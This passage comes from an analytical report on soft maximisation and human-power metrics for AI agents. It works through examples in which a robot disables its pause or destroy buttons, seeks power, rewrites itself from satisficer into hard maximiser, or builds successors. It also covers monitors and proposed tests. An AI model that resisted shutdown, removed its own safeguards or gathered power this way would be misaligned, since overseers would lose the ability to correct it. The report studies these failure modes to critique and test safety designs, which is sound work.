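Let x be the effective number of options the person has without the pill, and let the pill add v options, where v is less than 1 because the person does not use it reliably. Someone in a coma has one option left, which is to stay alive. The robot expects the person to take the pill with probability p per step. With ξ = η = 1, having the pill reduces the penalty from 1/x to 1/(x + v), a gain of roughly v/x² per step. Taking it raises the penalty to 1 for good, which costs about 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is now the robot's discount factor. The robot therefore hands over the pill only if

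p < (1 − γ)/γ × v/x²,

approximately, when x is large. For γ = 0.99 and x = 100, p must be below about v in a million. With v = ½, the person must be less likely than one in two million to take the pill in any given step.

The objective allows much more risk when a person has few options. If x is 2 instead of 100, the robot hands over the pill as long as p is below about 1 in 500, because the extra option is worth more to such a person and the coma takes less away. A human carer might well be more cautious with somebody who had so few options.

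A hard maximiser applies these thresholds strictly, while a soft agent avoids obvious dangers but is almost indifferent to moderate ones. Suppose the person with 100 options has a 1-in-100,000 chance per step of taking the pill, about 20 times the limit for v = ½. A soft robot with β = 5 still hands over the pill 39 per cent of the time. If the chance per step were 1 per cent, it would hand it over only about once in 300 million choices.

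In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham extend the idea, without a formal analysis, to things a person could use against others, such as weapons. They expect the robot to be even more reluctant in these cases, because the objective penalises inequality of power between people.

### Buttons that stop the robot

The most contested irreversible action is destroying the robot itself. Heitzig and Potham give the robot a pause button and a destroy button, and let it enable both, only the pause button, or neither. The person has y options while the robot is helping and fewer options, x, while it is paused or after it is destroyed. Each enabled button adds one option. In each step, the person pauses the robot with probability p and destroys it with probability q.

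In the 2026 paper's calculation, x and y must be numbers of options, as the 2025 supplement states. The paper labels them as individual power, which it elsewhere measures in bits, but with ξ = η = 1 it uses a penalty of 1/y, whereas a person with y bits would have a penalty of 2^(−y). A person with y = 100 therefore has about 6.6 bits. When x = 90 and y = 100, the robot enables the pause button as long as the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 11 per step. If x and y were in bits, it would do so only below about 1 in 1,000.

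Both papers assume β = ∞ here, so their proofs describe a hard maximiser. The table uses the 2026 paper's formulas with γ = 0.99, p = q = 1 per cent and y = 100. It also shows what a soft agent with β = 5 would do if it chose one setting permanently.

| Options left without the robot | | Neither button | Pause button only | Both buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Total penalty | 1.00 | **0.99** | 1.05 |
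| | Chance at β = 5 | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| 10 | Total penalty | **1.00** | 1.07 | 5.50 |
| | Chance at β = 5 | 58% | 42% | 0.01% |

If the person manages nearly as well alone, the hard maximiser enables only the pause button, because a pause removes some of the person's options temporarily while destruction removes them permanently. If the person depends heavily on the robot, it disables both buttons. With these settings, that happens when the person would keep fewer than about 49 of their 100 options without the robot. The 2025 supplement puts the threshold at about one option and concludes that the robot disables both buttons only if people are nearly powerless without it. The 2026 formulas do not support such a reassuring figure.

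The robot leaves the destroy button working only when it expects almost nobody to press it, or when people would lose very little without the robot. If q is 0.1 per cent, for example, the person must be able to keep about 92 of the 100 options without the robot. The more useful the robot is, the more people would lose without it, and the stronger its reason to prevent them from stopping it.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, because the robot resists destruction only when that increases total human power. But their model leaves out the main reason to have a destroy button, which is to stop a robot that people think is doing harm. In the model, a person presses the button at random and the robot always works properly, so destroying it is always a loss. If a real robot's metric or world model had a serious fault, the fault would also affect its estimate of what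 people lose by destroying it, and the robot would block the correction when people needed it.

Maximising softly doesn't solve this problem. In the first case, the soft robot leaves the destroy button working 28 per cent of the time, more often than a hard maximiser would, but it also disables the pause button 35 per cent of the time. In the second case, it hardly ever leaves the destroy button working.

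Heitzig and Potham describe changes to the world model that could help. One makes the robot assume that it may stop working at any moment, which gives it a reason to keep people from depending on it. In the button example, a less dependent person has a larger x, and the robot has less to lose by leaving the buttons alone. Another adds a small chance that the robot becomes permanently corrupted and starts to pursue the opposite of its objective. This would give the robot a reason to leave people a way of destroying it, though a weaker one if it expected its corrupted self to disable the button first. A designer can also give the robot no action that disables a button, though it might still find indirect ways to stop people from pressing one.

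### Power as a limit instead of a goal

The metric can also rule out actions before the agent chooses among the rest. The appendix to the 2026 paper defines a *permissible* action as one after which

expected total penalty ≤ present penalty / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the total penalty if human power stayed at its present level forever. Within this limit, the agent could pursue another aim, such as helping its user in an assistance game. For one person with 3 bits and γ = 0.99, the limit is 12.5. An action that permanently leaves the person with 2 bits has a total penalty of 25, so the agent is not allowed to take it, however useful it would be to somebody else's project.

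A limit of this kind lets a designer deal with the two kinds of harm separately. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, 900 took away people's choices, 99 were worth 3 bits, and one flawed plan had a true value of −10. Without a limit, the best β gave an expected true value of about 2.2. If people now have 3 bits, the limit removes all 900. The best setting for the remaining 100 plans is β = 0, which picks the flawed plan only 1 per cent of the time and has an expected true value of 2.87. The limit handles the recognised harms, so the softness only has to deal with the unrecognised one. (If the good plans differed greatly in value, a β above 0 could still be worthwhile.)

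However, the limit applies to an *average*, so it still permits gambles that risk irreversible losses. Suppose an action will permanently either give the only person one more bit of power or take away every choice they have. If they start with 10 bits, the action is permissible only if the chance of losing everything is below about 0.05 per cent. That threshold rises to 6.7 per cent if they start with 3 bits and to one in three if they start with 1 bit, so the people with the least power again get the least protection.

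A stricter rule would limit the *probability* of a permanent loss instead. The agent would first discard every action with more than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of permanently disempowering someone, and then choose softly among the rest. The limit would have to cover the agent's whole period of operation, because the small risks allowed at each decision would otherwise add up, as a soft agent's slips do. Both kinds of limit depend on the world model, so if the model represents the rotten staircase as sound, the agent is still allowed to open the way to it.

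Heitzig and Potham also warn that a rule against reducing power may be impossible to satisfy. Their button example shows how easily this happens. Suppose both buttons work, and the person would keep 90 of their 100 options without the robot. The two buttons bring the person's options to 102, so the limit is 0.98. The total penalty is 1.05 for leaving both buttons on, 0.99 for turning off the destroy button, and 1.00 for turning off both, so no setting is permissible. If the agent then falls back on the setting with the lowest penalty, it turns off the destroy button. A designer who wants people to keep that button has to protect it with a separate rule that the agent may not trade off against anything else.

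## Checking for power-seeking and for less cautious successors

An agent can stay within a limit on each action and still gradually acquire the means to do great harm later. *Power-seeking* means acquiring such means, for example by staying switched on, gathering resources or keeping many options open. A theorem about how many goals favour power gives a reason to doubt that softness reduces power-seeking, even though a soft agent doesn't insist on the highest possible score.

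### Counting the goals that favour power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate their theorem with the video game Pac-Man. The agent can go left and die at once, or go right and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose its utility function gives these three outcomes 2, 1 and 0 bits in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit does in the other four. When death has the highest value, swapping its value with either fruit's makes staying alive the agent's best choice.

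The general definition applies to any decision rule that takes a goal as its input. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here death and the two fruits. The rule is *retargetable* from A to B if, for every goal that makes the agent more likely to choose A than B, some reshuffling of the values makes it more likely to choose B than A. If n reshufflings do this and never produce the same goal twice, each goal that favours A can be matched with n goals that favour B, and no two goals that favour A share a match. So among all the reshuffled versions of a goal, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In the example, n is 2.

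The table applies several rules to the example and gives the chance that the agent stays alive.

| Rule | Death scores lowest | Death scores in the middle | Death scores highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maximisation | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 86% | 71% | 43% | 67% |
| Satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
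| Quantilizer with q = ½ and equal base probabilities | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Purely random choice | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The average is the same in every row because these rules depend only on scores. Over the six orders, each outcome has each score equally often, so the agent chooses each outcome a third of the time on average, and two of the three require it to stay alive. If 1,000 outcomes required survival and one did not, the average would be 99.9 per cent for every rule. Softening only makes the agent's behaviour depend less on its goal. When the goal gives death the highest score, the Boltzmann agent stays alive 43 per cent of the time, while the hard maximiser never does.

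Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for all these rules, for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, and even for an agent that *minimises* utility. A rule that makes an agent always choose death, whatever the agent's goal, is not retargetable.

Their proof for quantilizers assumes that every option has the same base probability, but a base distribution taken from trusted people can remove the tendency to seek power. Suppose these people would accept being switched off 98 per cent of the time and resist in each of two ways 1 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then resists at most 20 per cent of the time, whatever its goal. This protection comes from the people's habits, since a quantilizer with the same q but equal base probabilities would resist under most goals.

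### What the theorem does not predict

The theorem describes a tendency across possible goals, so it doesn't predict what an agent with one chosen goal will do. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results need not be worrying if an agent's goals agree with human interests. They also measure power by how many outcomes an agent can reach, which is different from power over people.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) develops these limits into a broader critique. It mainly concerns an earlier theorem about optimal agents, but most of it also applies to this one. One objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but nobody expects even a moderately decent person to harm her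 for that reason. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects designers to choose goals badly needs a separate argument for that.

Another objection is to how the model counts states. Few goals favour being switched off because it is usually a single state. Thorstad imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would lead the agent into Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, their number is a poor guide to its behaviour. Otherwise, designers could easily make agents harmless by replacing shutdown with Dreamland.

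Thorstad also questions whether wanting to keep its options open would lead an agent to disempower humanity. The agent might want some power, but much less than that would require. Removing people could even reduce its options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

These objections are strong reasons not to use the theorem to forecast catastrophe. They are weaker as a defence of soft maximisation, because the theorem still shows that choosing softly does not by itself remove the tendency to seek power. Any protection has to come from the goal, the base distribution or some additional rule.

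The designers of an agent that scores human power have already chosen its goal, so it matters little how many other goals favour power. The metric has bounded value, aversion to risk and priority for the worst off, three features that Thorstad mentions as ways to resist harmful trade-offs. But in the earlier example, the metric itself gave the agent a reason to disable its destroy button.

### Modest goals can still cause conflict

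When the SatisfIA team introduced its aspiration-based agents, a reader objected that the main danger comes from conflicting goals, not maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still expect people to shut it down. The surest way to get them might then be to make people unable to interfere.

Whether a satisficer would do this depends on its threshold and the available plans. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 90 per cent chance of success, and two of the five plans that qualify disable human opposition. If it picks among the five at random, it chooses a hostile plan 40 per cent of the time. If the threshold is 99 per cent and only the hostile plans reach it, the satisficer always chooses one of them.

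Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem. He replied that an agent should choose among adequate plans using explicit safety criteria rather than plain randomness, because harmful plans may be too common for random choice to avoid. One criterion would measure the agent's own power and resources at each step, although exact measures may be too hard to compute. Heitzig also thought that an agent should reject a task like making a trillion paperclips because the task would interfere with other people's goals. For the most powerful systems, a jury of people might have to approve each plan.

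Heitzig doubted that the power-seeking results covered these designs. He had seen no formal proof for all rules based on expected utility, and suspected that the argument assumed random choice. Turner and Tadepalli's appendix contains such a proof, and it doesn't assume random choice. But the proof covers only rules that depend solely on expected utilities, so it doesn't apply to an agent that also uses a separate safety criterion.

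The paperclip objection is weaker against an agent that scores human power, because disabling people would lower its score. But even when both the agent and the people have modest goals, they can conflict if the people want to give up options. Suppose the residents of a village can reach eight places and want to close a road permanently for quiet, after which they could reach only four. If the agent stops them, they lose only the option of closing the road. With the parameters used before (ξ, η and ρ at 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and β = 5), an agent that is sure they will close it stops them about 97 per cent of the time.

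### Gaining power while helping people

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might gain more power for itself than for the people it serves. In their example, a robot does research and shares its findings, but only the robot can directly use any that people cannot understand. In their 2025 paper, they also list growing inequality of power between individual people and AI systems as a possible result.

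Their metric counts only human power, so a gain in the robot's power doesn't change the score. Suppose project X would leave a person with 5 bits of power and give the robot overwhelming power, while project Y would leave the person with 4.9 bits and give the robot little power. A hard maximiser chooses X. A soft agent with β = 5 chooses X 59 per cent of the time, and that probability would be the same if both projects gave the robot equal power.

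Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether such power is a problem if human power grows with it. It might not be if the metric and the world model were always right. But the case for maximising softly is based on the possibility that they may be wrong, and a powerful robot can do far more damage than a weak one through the same mistake.

The proposal described earlier for the buttons, to include a small chance that the robot becomes corrupted, would penalise the robot's power. Suppose that after X, a corrupted robot could permanently remove all the person's choices, while after Y it could do no harm. A hard maximiser prefers Y if the chance of corruption is above about 1 in 43,000 per step. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the soft agent prefers Y by about 550 to 1. The designer has to choose this chance, and the world model has to correctly predict what a corrupted robot could do with its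 power.

Another approach is to estimate how many goals the robot could attain if it had them, and limit that number. This would apply Heitzig's suggestion about safety criteria to the research example. The robot could then choose X only if doing so kept it within the limit.

### How a satisficer could become a maximiser

An agent that starts with a cautious decision rule may be able to change the rule or build another agent without it. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this can be an easy way to meet a target. Suppose an agent needs an expected total of at least nine paperclips. It could work out a complicated plan for making them or, if it can rewrite its own program, turn itself into a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. The second option may be simpler, and if the target is achievable, the maximiser's expected total will reach it.

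A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, who accepts any expected total of nine paperclips or more, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss, she would turn down the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

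Other commenters point out that this problem depends on how Sally makes decisions. If she chose a complete strategy at the start and kept to it, she could plan to turn down the nine paperclips. If her utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, she would gain nothing from the tenth. If her utility fell to zero outside a range, she would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong answers that an agent of this last kind is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

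These replies show that a satisficer doesn't always have a reason to rewrite itself. But it could still do so, because an ordinary satisficing rule allows any action that meets the target. The agent could also build a separate maximiser that keeps working after the target is met. Armstrong thinks it is very tricky to write a reliable ban on becoming or releasing anything like a maximiser.

### Testing the soft rules

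A quantilizer builds a maximiser at most 1/q times as often as its base distribution does. If trusted people would release an unsupervised maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. But if the agent works in AI research and its base distribution comes from engineers who train hard maximisers in 10 per cent of their projects, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could build one every time. The designer therefore has to check what the base distribution contains for the particular job and apply the bound to the whole project, as with any multi-step plan.

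Reweighting a base distribution gives less protection against building a maximiser if the agent scores that plan very highly. Suppose people would build a maximiser in one in a million decisions, and the agent scores building it 5 bits higher than every other plan. At β = 5, the agent builds it about 97 per cent of the time.

Aspiration-based agents have some protection against building a successor that maximises the quantity in their target. An agent that has to bring home about fourteen apples would miss its target if it built a machine that collected a million. But it could meet the target by building a machine that maximises the *chance* of bringing home exactly fourteen, and that machine could use drastic methods to be certain of success. The designer therefore still needs a separate safety criterion.

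The plain Boltzmann rule has no base distribution, so the agent's choice of action depends entirely on the score. A power metric would give a very low score to a successor that took people's resources to make paperclips. But a hard maximiser of the same metric would score higher than the agent itself, because it never picks a lower-scoring action by chance. The agent calculates this as if the metric and the world model were correct, so it counts the score lost through softness but not the protection softness gives against unrecognised harm.

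Suppose one person has 3 bits, and at each step the agent can either do nothing or permanently remove all the person's choices. Before the first step, the agent has one chance to become a hard maximiser. It correctly predicts how it would behave if it stayed soft, and the other parameters are the same as before.

| β | Expected total penalty if it stays soft | Expected total penalty if it becomes hard | Chance that it becomes hard |
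|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3 | 12.5 | 89% |
| 3 | 98.2 | 12.5 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 53% |
| 7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |

At β = 1 and β = 3, the agent expects its own slips to cause a disaster, so it has a strong reason to stop being soft. At β = 5 it has little to gain by stopping, but the rule still gives it a 53 per cent chance of doing so. The change is permanent, so it needs to happen only once. If the agent got ten such chances, with roughly even odds each time, it would remain soft in only about one run in a thousand.

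Heitzig and Potham's result about binding promises also suggests that a soft robot would have reason to give up its softness. They prove that a hard-maximising robot does best by committing to the policy with the highest power score, if a perfectly rational person can rely on the promise. People can plan better when they know what the robot will do. The proof assumes β = ∞, but a soft robot would have the same reason to make such a promise, and would also rule out its own slips by doing so. Heitzig and Potham consider making commitments a desirable behaviour, so a designer who wants to preserve softness would have to restrict which promises the robot can make.

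The most direct protection is to give the agent no action that changes its decision rule, and to require human approval before it trains or releases another agent. These restrictions should also cover delegation, since an agent could hire an outside optimiser without changing its own program. They are easier to enforce on a small planner with a fixed list of actions than on an agent that can write and run code.

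### What competition does to softness

Even if the agent never removes its softness, it gives up a little expected score in every decision, and the difference can become large when gains compound. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the hard-maximising one grows by 10 per cent a year while the soft one grows by 9 per cent. After a century, the hard-maximising firm will be about 2.5 times as large, provided its metric does not fail.

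Developers may therefore increase β or drop the base distribution to keep up. As described earlier, some makers of reasoning models have already dropped the KL penalty, which shows that developers may give up a restraint when it gets in the way of training. But those models had rewards that were easier to check than human power, and dropping one penalty doesn't show that developers would remove every other safeguard.

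Useful training methods may also be the ones to which the power-seeking theorem applies. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game where a player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early learning method, could not train an agent to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms and find a sword there. If the agent stays in the first room because a key there has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Customers want methods they can use for many different tasks, and this flexibility makes a method more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli describe the extension to advanced real-world agents as speculation.

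Competition doesn't always favour harder optimisation. When pushing a metric too far makes a product visibly worse, its developer has a commercial reason to stop early. The pressure to abandon soft maximisation is stronger when the harm is rare, appears late or falls on people outside the company. Developers are also least likely to discover these harms through ordinary sales and testing.

Rival agents can add to the pressure to become a hard maximiser, because losing to them could lower the power metric. Suppose an agent that protects people's power competes with one that would reduce it. People will have 3 bits of power if the first agent wins and 1 bit if it loses. If its chance of winning is 40 per cent as a soft maximiser and 50 per cent as a hard one, becoming hard lowers its expected penalty from 0.35 to 0.31. At β = 5, it would choose to become hard 64 per cent of the time.

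A designer can reduce the competitive disadvantage of softness by making only high-stakes choices soft, or by setting strict limits on recognised harm and leaving the agent free to optimise within them. Either approach is easier to keep under competition, though it may also protect against fewer mistakes. A common rule for all developers would reduce the disadvantage further, because no developer would gain by abandoning softness first. Inspectors would have to keep checking the running agent, because the operator of an explicit planner can remove the softness by changing one number.

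## Building the agent and testing the claim

In the planner that Heitzig and Potham describe, the softness parameter enters at one step of a longer calculation. For each state in its world model, the agent does the following:

1. For each person and each possible goal, it predicts how the person would act. The prediction mixes habit with imperfect planning. In the 2025 version, people plan as if the robot will take the worst action it has not ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make promises.
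2. It scores each of its own actions, using the values of the states that may follow.
3. It turns these scores into probabilities with the soft rule.
4. It works out each person's capability for each goal, given these probabilities.
5. It combines the capabilities into power, a reward and the long-term value of the state.

If the world has final states and no loops, the agent can compute an exact answer by working backwards from the final states, which is called *backward induction*. Each state's value depends only on later values, which the agent has already computed, so one pass is enough and there is only one solution.

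This works only in small worlds. A grid with 20 cells, one robot, one person, a key and a door has up to 16,800 states: 20 positions for the robot, 20 for the person, 21 for the key (including the robot's hand) and 2 for the door. Three more people raise the maximum to about 134 million. The robot can also walk back to where it was, which creates loops, so the agent has to treat the same situation at different time steps as separate states or use another method.

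### Learning in two phases

For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham replace the exact calculation with learning by trial and error in the world model. In the first phase, simulated people practise every possible goal while the robot learns to obstruct them, which produces the cautious human planning of step 1. In the second phase, the human model stays fixed. The robot acts while the simulated people pursue randomly drawn goals, and it updates its estimates of people's capabilities, their power and its own values.

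Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less certain about the second. People's capabilities depend on the robot's policy, the policy depends on the robot's reward, and the reward depends on those capabilities, so an error in any of the three can feed back into itself.

Even the first phase can settle on a wrong answer, because the equations for human behaviour may have several solutions. The 2025 supplement gives an example with two states. In the first, a person can stay and get a reward of 1, or leave for the second, where they get no further reward. Staying is better, but by how much depends on whether they will also stay later. If they stay with probability p at each step and their discount factor is 0.99, staying is worth Q = 1/(1 − 0.99p). The Boltzmann rule then requires p = 1/(1 + e^(−β_h × Q)), where β_h is the person's rationality. At β_h = 0.1, three values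 of p satisfy both equations.

| Chance of staying at each step | Value of staying |
|---|---|
| 55.5% | 2.2 |
| 98.7% | 43 |
| 99.995% | 99.5 |

Each solution confirms itself. A person who will probably leave soon gains little by staying now, so they hardly bother to stay.

The supplement's printed numbers do not satisfy its equations. It gives three solutions for β_h between about 0.2 and 0.78, but the equations give three between 0.074 and 0.289. This matters for a remedy Heitzig and Potham consider, which is to start at β_h = 0, where there is only one solution, and follow that solution as β_h rises. They say this would follow the most optimistic solution, but it follows the most pessimistic one until β_h reaches 0.289, where that solution disappears and the predicted chance of staying jumps from 79 to almost 100 per cent.

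The person in this example collects a reward at every step. A goal in the power metric counts only once, but the problem can still arise. Suppose a stuck door opens on one push in twenty, and at each step the person either pushes or gives up for good. With β_h = 6.5, which is within the range Heitzig and Potham suggest for ordinary human error, the person's capability for getting through could be either 0.13 or 0.75. Cutting off the calculation after a fixed number of steps removes the loops and gives a single answer. But in this case the answer never rises above 0.13, however many steps are allowed, because the calculation starts from a last step after which the person can't push again.

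### The experiment on the grid

The grid experiment used the simplest version of the learning method, which stores a separate number for each state and action. Heitzig and Potham set ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, a final β of 5 and both discount factors at 0.99. They trained the robot with five random seeds, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way.

During training, the simulated human received additional reward for moving closer to its goal. Both human and robot also received exploration bonuses that faded over time, so softness was not the only source of exploration. The robot's bonus started at 50, while its power reward lies between −1 and 0 per step as long as the human has at least 0 bits of power. The starting value of β is 1 in the main text but 0.1 in the supplement, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code for the settings.

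The result shows that the power metric can lead a robot to help someone without being told what they want. It is weak evidence of how reliably this happens, because five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

The experiment provides even less evidence about safety. It included no hard-maximising robot or robot with a utility function for comparison, no possible catastrophe, and no known flaw in the metric or the model that softness could guard against. It also had only one human, so it could not test how the robot divides power between people.

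Heitzig and Potham report the order in which the robot did things but not how long it took, so it is also unclear how much softness slows the robot down. Suppose the human can reach 4 cells while the door is locked and 16 once it is open. If the robot had to choose once between opening the door and leaving it locked forever, the odds of it opening the door would be 2,048 to 1. But the robot chooses again at every step. If it is about ten steps from unlocking the door, a step in the wrong direction delays it by only two steps, so the odds of it moving the right way are only about 1.3 to 1. A robot with these settings could wander a good deal before helping.

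### A hard maximum in the neural network version

The supplement also describes a neural-network version for worlds too large to store state by state, but reports no results for it. This version chooses actions with the soft rule but learns their values with a hard maximum. It updates each value as if the robot will take the best-scoring action at the next step, whereas the main equations average over the possible next actions, weighted by how likely the soft robot is to take them.

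The difference affects how the robot prepares for its own mistakes. In the earlier example, the last box contains a switch that destroys the world. A robot with β = 3 that correctly predicts its own mistakes opens that box 0.2 per cent of the time, while a robot that learns its values with a hard maximum ignores those mistakes and opens it 89 per cent of the time.

Once the box is open, the hard maximum is safer. The robot that predicts its slips expects to lose the world anyway and destroys it with a probability of 49 per cent per step. The hard-maximum robot ignores its slips and still expects a good future, so its probability is only about 1 in 4,100 per step, although over 10,000 steps this rises to 91 per cent. The network version would therefore behave differently from the agent in the main equations, even with the same metric and the same β.

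### How model errors become wishful thinking

The agent computes its reward from its world model, so if the model overestimates people's power, the agent overestimates its reward. Suppose the agent is choosing a menu of options for a person whose rationality is β_h = 1, but the value in the agent's model is 3. The agent offers nineteen options and predicts that the person will pick the right one 53 per cent of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. In reality, they pick the right one 13 per cent of the time and have −1.6 bits. A menu of two options would have given them 0.1 bits.

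Underestimating the person's rationality is less harmful. If their rationality is 3 and the model puts it at 1, the agent offers two options and the person has 0.9 bits instead of a possible 2.4. They miss an opportunity, but the menu doesn't overwhelm them. Softness hardly helps when the model overestimates their rationality, because at β = 5, with ξ = η = 1, the agent prefers nineteen options to two by about 209 to 1.

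Heitzig and Potham warn that such errors could come from how the world model is trained, how detailed it is or which possible goals are chosen. A prediction can also change what people do, so they suggest having the model predict what would happen if nobody acted on its prediction.

The two changes to the world model mentioned earlier guard against a different kind of failure, in which the robot breaks down or turns hostile. Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming that the probability of a breakdown at each step is greater than 1 − γ_r, which is 1 per cent when γ_r = 0.99. Suppose the robot can either teach a person a skill, which leaves them with 3 bits while it works and 2 bits after it stops, or do everything for them, which leaves them with 3.5 bits while it works and none afterwards. With ξ = η = 1 and β = 5, a robot that assumes it will work forever chooses doing everything over teaching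 with odds of about 6 to 1. If it assumes a 1.1 per cent chance per step of stopping for good, it chooses teaching with odds of about 230 to 1.

If the robot turns hostile, the calculation reverses the sign of its reward from that point on. The power law works only with negative values, and the hostile robot's values are positive, so this hedge needs an extra rule that the papers do not give.

Both hedges make people less dependent on a robot that may fail, but they don't correct a model that overestimates people's abilities. A robot that never failed would still act on those overestimates.

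### Checking the model against what people achieve

Observing real people is a more direct check. If the agent predicts that someone will pick the right option 53 per cent of the time and they do so only 13 per cent of the time, its model is wrong. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proposes a monitor based on such records. It measures how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the possible goals an average session satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them.

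Suppose there are eight possible goals, people attain the one they are pursuing 90 per cent of the time, and a session satisfies 1.2 goals on average. A goal picked at random would then be satisfied 15 per cent of the time. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.15, the monitor computes

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which gives 2.0 bits out of a possible 3. If an update to the system cuts the success rate to 50 per cent and the average stays at 1.2 goals, the result falls to 0.5 bits.

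This number is a lower limit on how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happened. It doesn't measure success, and can even rise when people reliably fail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which swapping the results of two choices cuts the success rate from 90 per cent to zero, yet an observer could learn just as much about what the person wanted. An operator should therefore watch the success rate as well. Somebody also has to record what people wanted, which the agent was designed not to need. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the monitor as a reward, because that would corrupt the measurement.

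### A fixed rule or an instructed language model

Heitzig and Potham's design has two parts that a builder can make separately. A learned world model predicts what will happen, and a short human-written program uses the predictions to choose an action. A quicker alternative is to instruct a language model to increase human power without specifying how.

Heitzig has tried the alternative with a bot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions were to increase human power but explicitly not to maximise it. He reports that it reasoned well about the purpose but often told people that it was trying to maximise human empowerment. This is an anecdote about how one bot described itself, and the bot may have chosen its words loosely without acting like a maximiser.

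A language model's operator can adjust how randomly it chooses words, but that setting controls the odds between possible next words, which have no fixed relation to how much power people will have in ten years. In the explicit planner, β directly controls the odds between actions according to their long-term scores. An inspector can read β's value, change it and run the same decision again.

The planner's weak point is its world model, which may be a neural network as hard to inspect as a language model. If the world model is too optimistic about the results of actions, a fixed decision rule will reliably choose bad ones. Heitzig also concedes that systems of this kind are not yet as useful as those that learn to make decisions themselves. He favours a planner that first rejects actions with more than a small chance of reducing human power. Learned components would then score the remaining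 actions for qualities such as honesty and legality, and a soft rule would choose among them. This design uses the power metric to limit which actions are allowed, so tests of an agent that maximises that metric would only partly apply to it.

### What others can check so far

The 2025 paper comes with code for the grid experiment and instructions for repeating all five runs. Heitzig and Potham promised that a companion to their 2026 paper would include empirical tests and methods for larger worlds. A search in early December 2026 found no companion paper, independent replication or report from an independent red team.

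Ruiz-Serra and colleagues published their paper in November 2026. Heitzig is a co-author, so it is not an independent check. They scored 50,000 randomly generated states in simulations and trained no agent. They do not claim that human power is a safe objective by itself, and they say that a robot maximising it can game the choice of goals. They announce a separate paper on that problem and a possible fix.

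It also describes small worlds that testers could reuse. In one, a robot can either activate a board of seven switches unrelated to a person's four goals or let the person attain whichever goal they choose. Over three steps, the board scores 9 bits on channel capacity and the useful help only 3.7. The power metric ranks the useful help higher because the board leaves every goal out of reach.

### A test of the four combinations

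A test of the safety claim would need the four agents from the start of this report: hard and soft maximisers of a utility function, and hard and soft maximisers of the power metric. They should have the same world model, planning method and list of actions. The utility function should be bounded in the same way as the power metric.

Testers could start with the grid with the key. The designer's utility function could count only whether the person stands on the green square, while the power metric counts every cell the person can reach. The same β would not make the two soft agents equally soft, because their scores have different scales. Testers could try several values of β and compare agents that give up the same share of their achievable score, say 5 per cent, in a world without errors.

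The next step is to plant errors, some in the shared world model and others in the metrics. The world model could show a rotten floor as sound or overestimate a person's abilities. The utility function could specify the wrong square, and the list of goals could count one room eight times. Testers should vary how much each error raises the score, how much harm it does, and how many of the available plans contain it, since the Boltzmann rule is sensitive to that number. Some worlds should contain only recognised harms, because softness is likely to do worse in them.

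A fall through the floor should be permanent in half of the worlds and repairable in the other half. Runs should last for 10, 1,000 or 100,000 decisions to show how small risks accumulate. The long runs would also help compare agents that choose softly at every step with agents that softly choose a whole plan once.

For every run, testers should record:

- the true value, calculated from what really happens and not from the agent's model;
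- the score the agent expected, so that the difference measures wishful thinking;
- the number of irreversible harms, with recognised and unrecognised ones counted separately;
- the outcome for the person who ends up worst off;
- how long the agent takes to help, and how much value it loses when there are no errors;
- how many goals the robot itself could attain, and whether it disables its buttons or removes its softness.

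The pattern of irreversible harms would then show which part of the design matters.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both power agents cause less harm than both utility agents, and softness changes little | The metric provides the safety |
| Both soft agents cause less harm than both hard agents, whatever the metric | Softness provides the safety |
| Only the soft power agent causes less harm | The two have to work together |
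| The soft agents cause fewer unrecognised harms but more recognised ones | The safer choice depends on which harms are more common and more serious |

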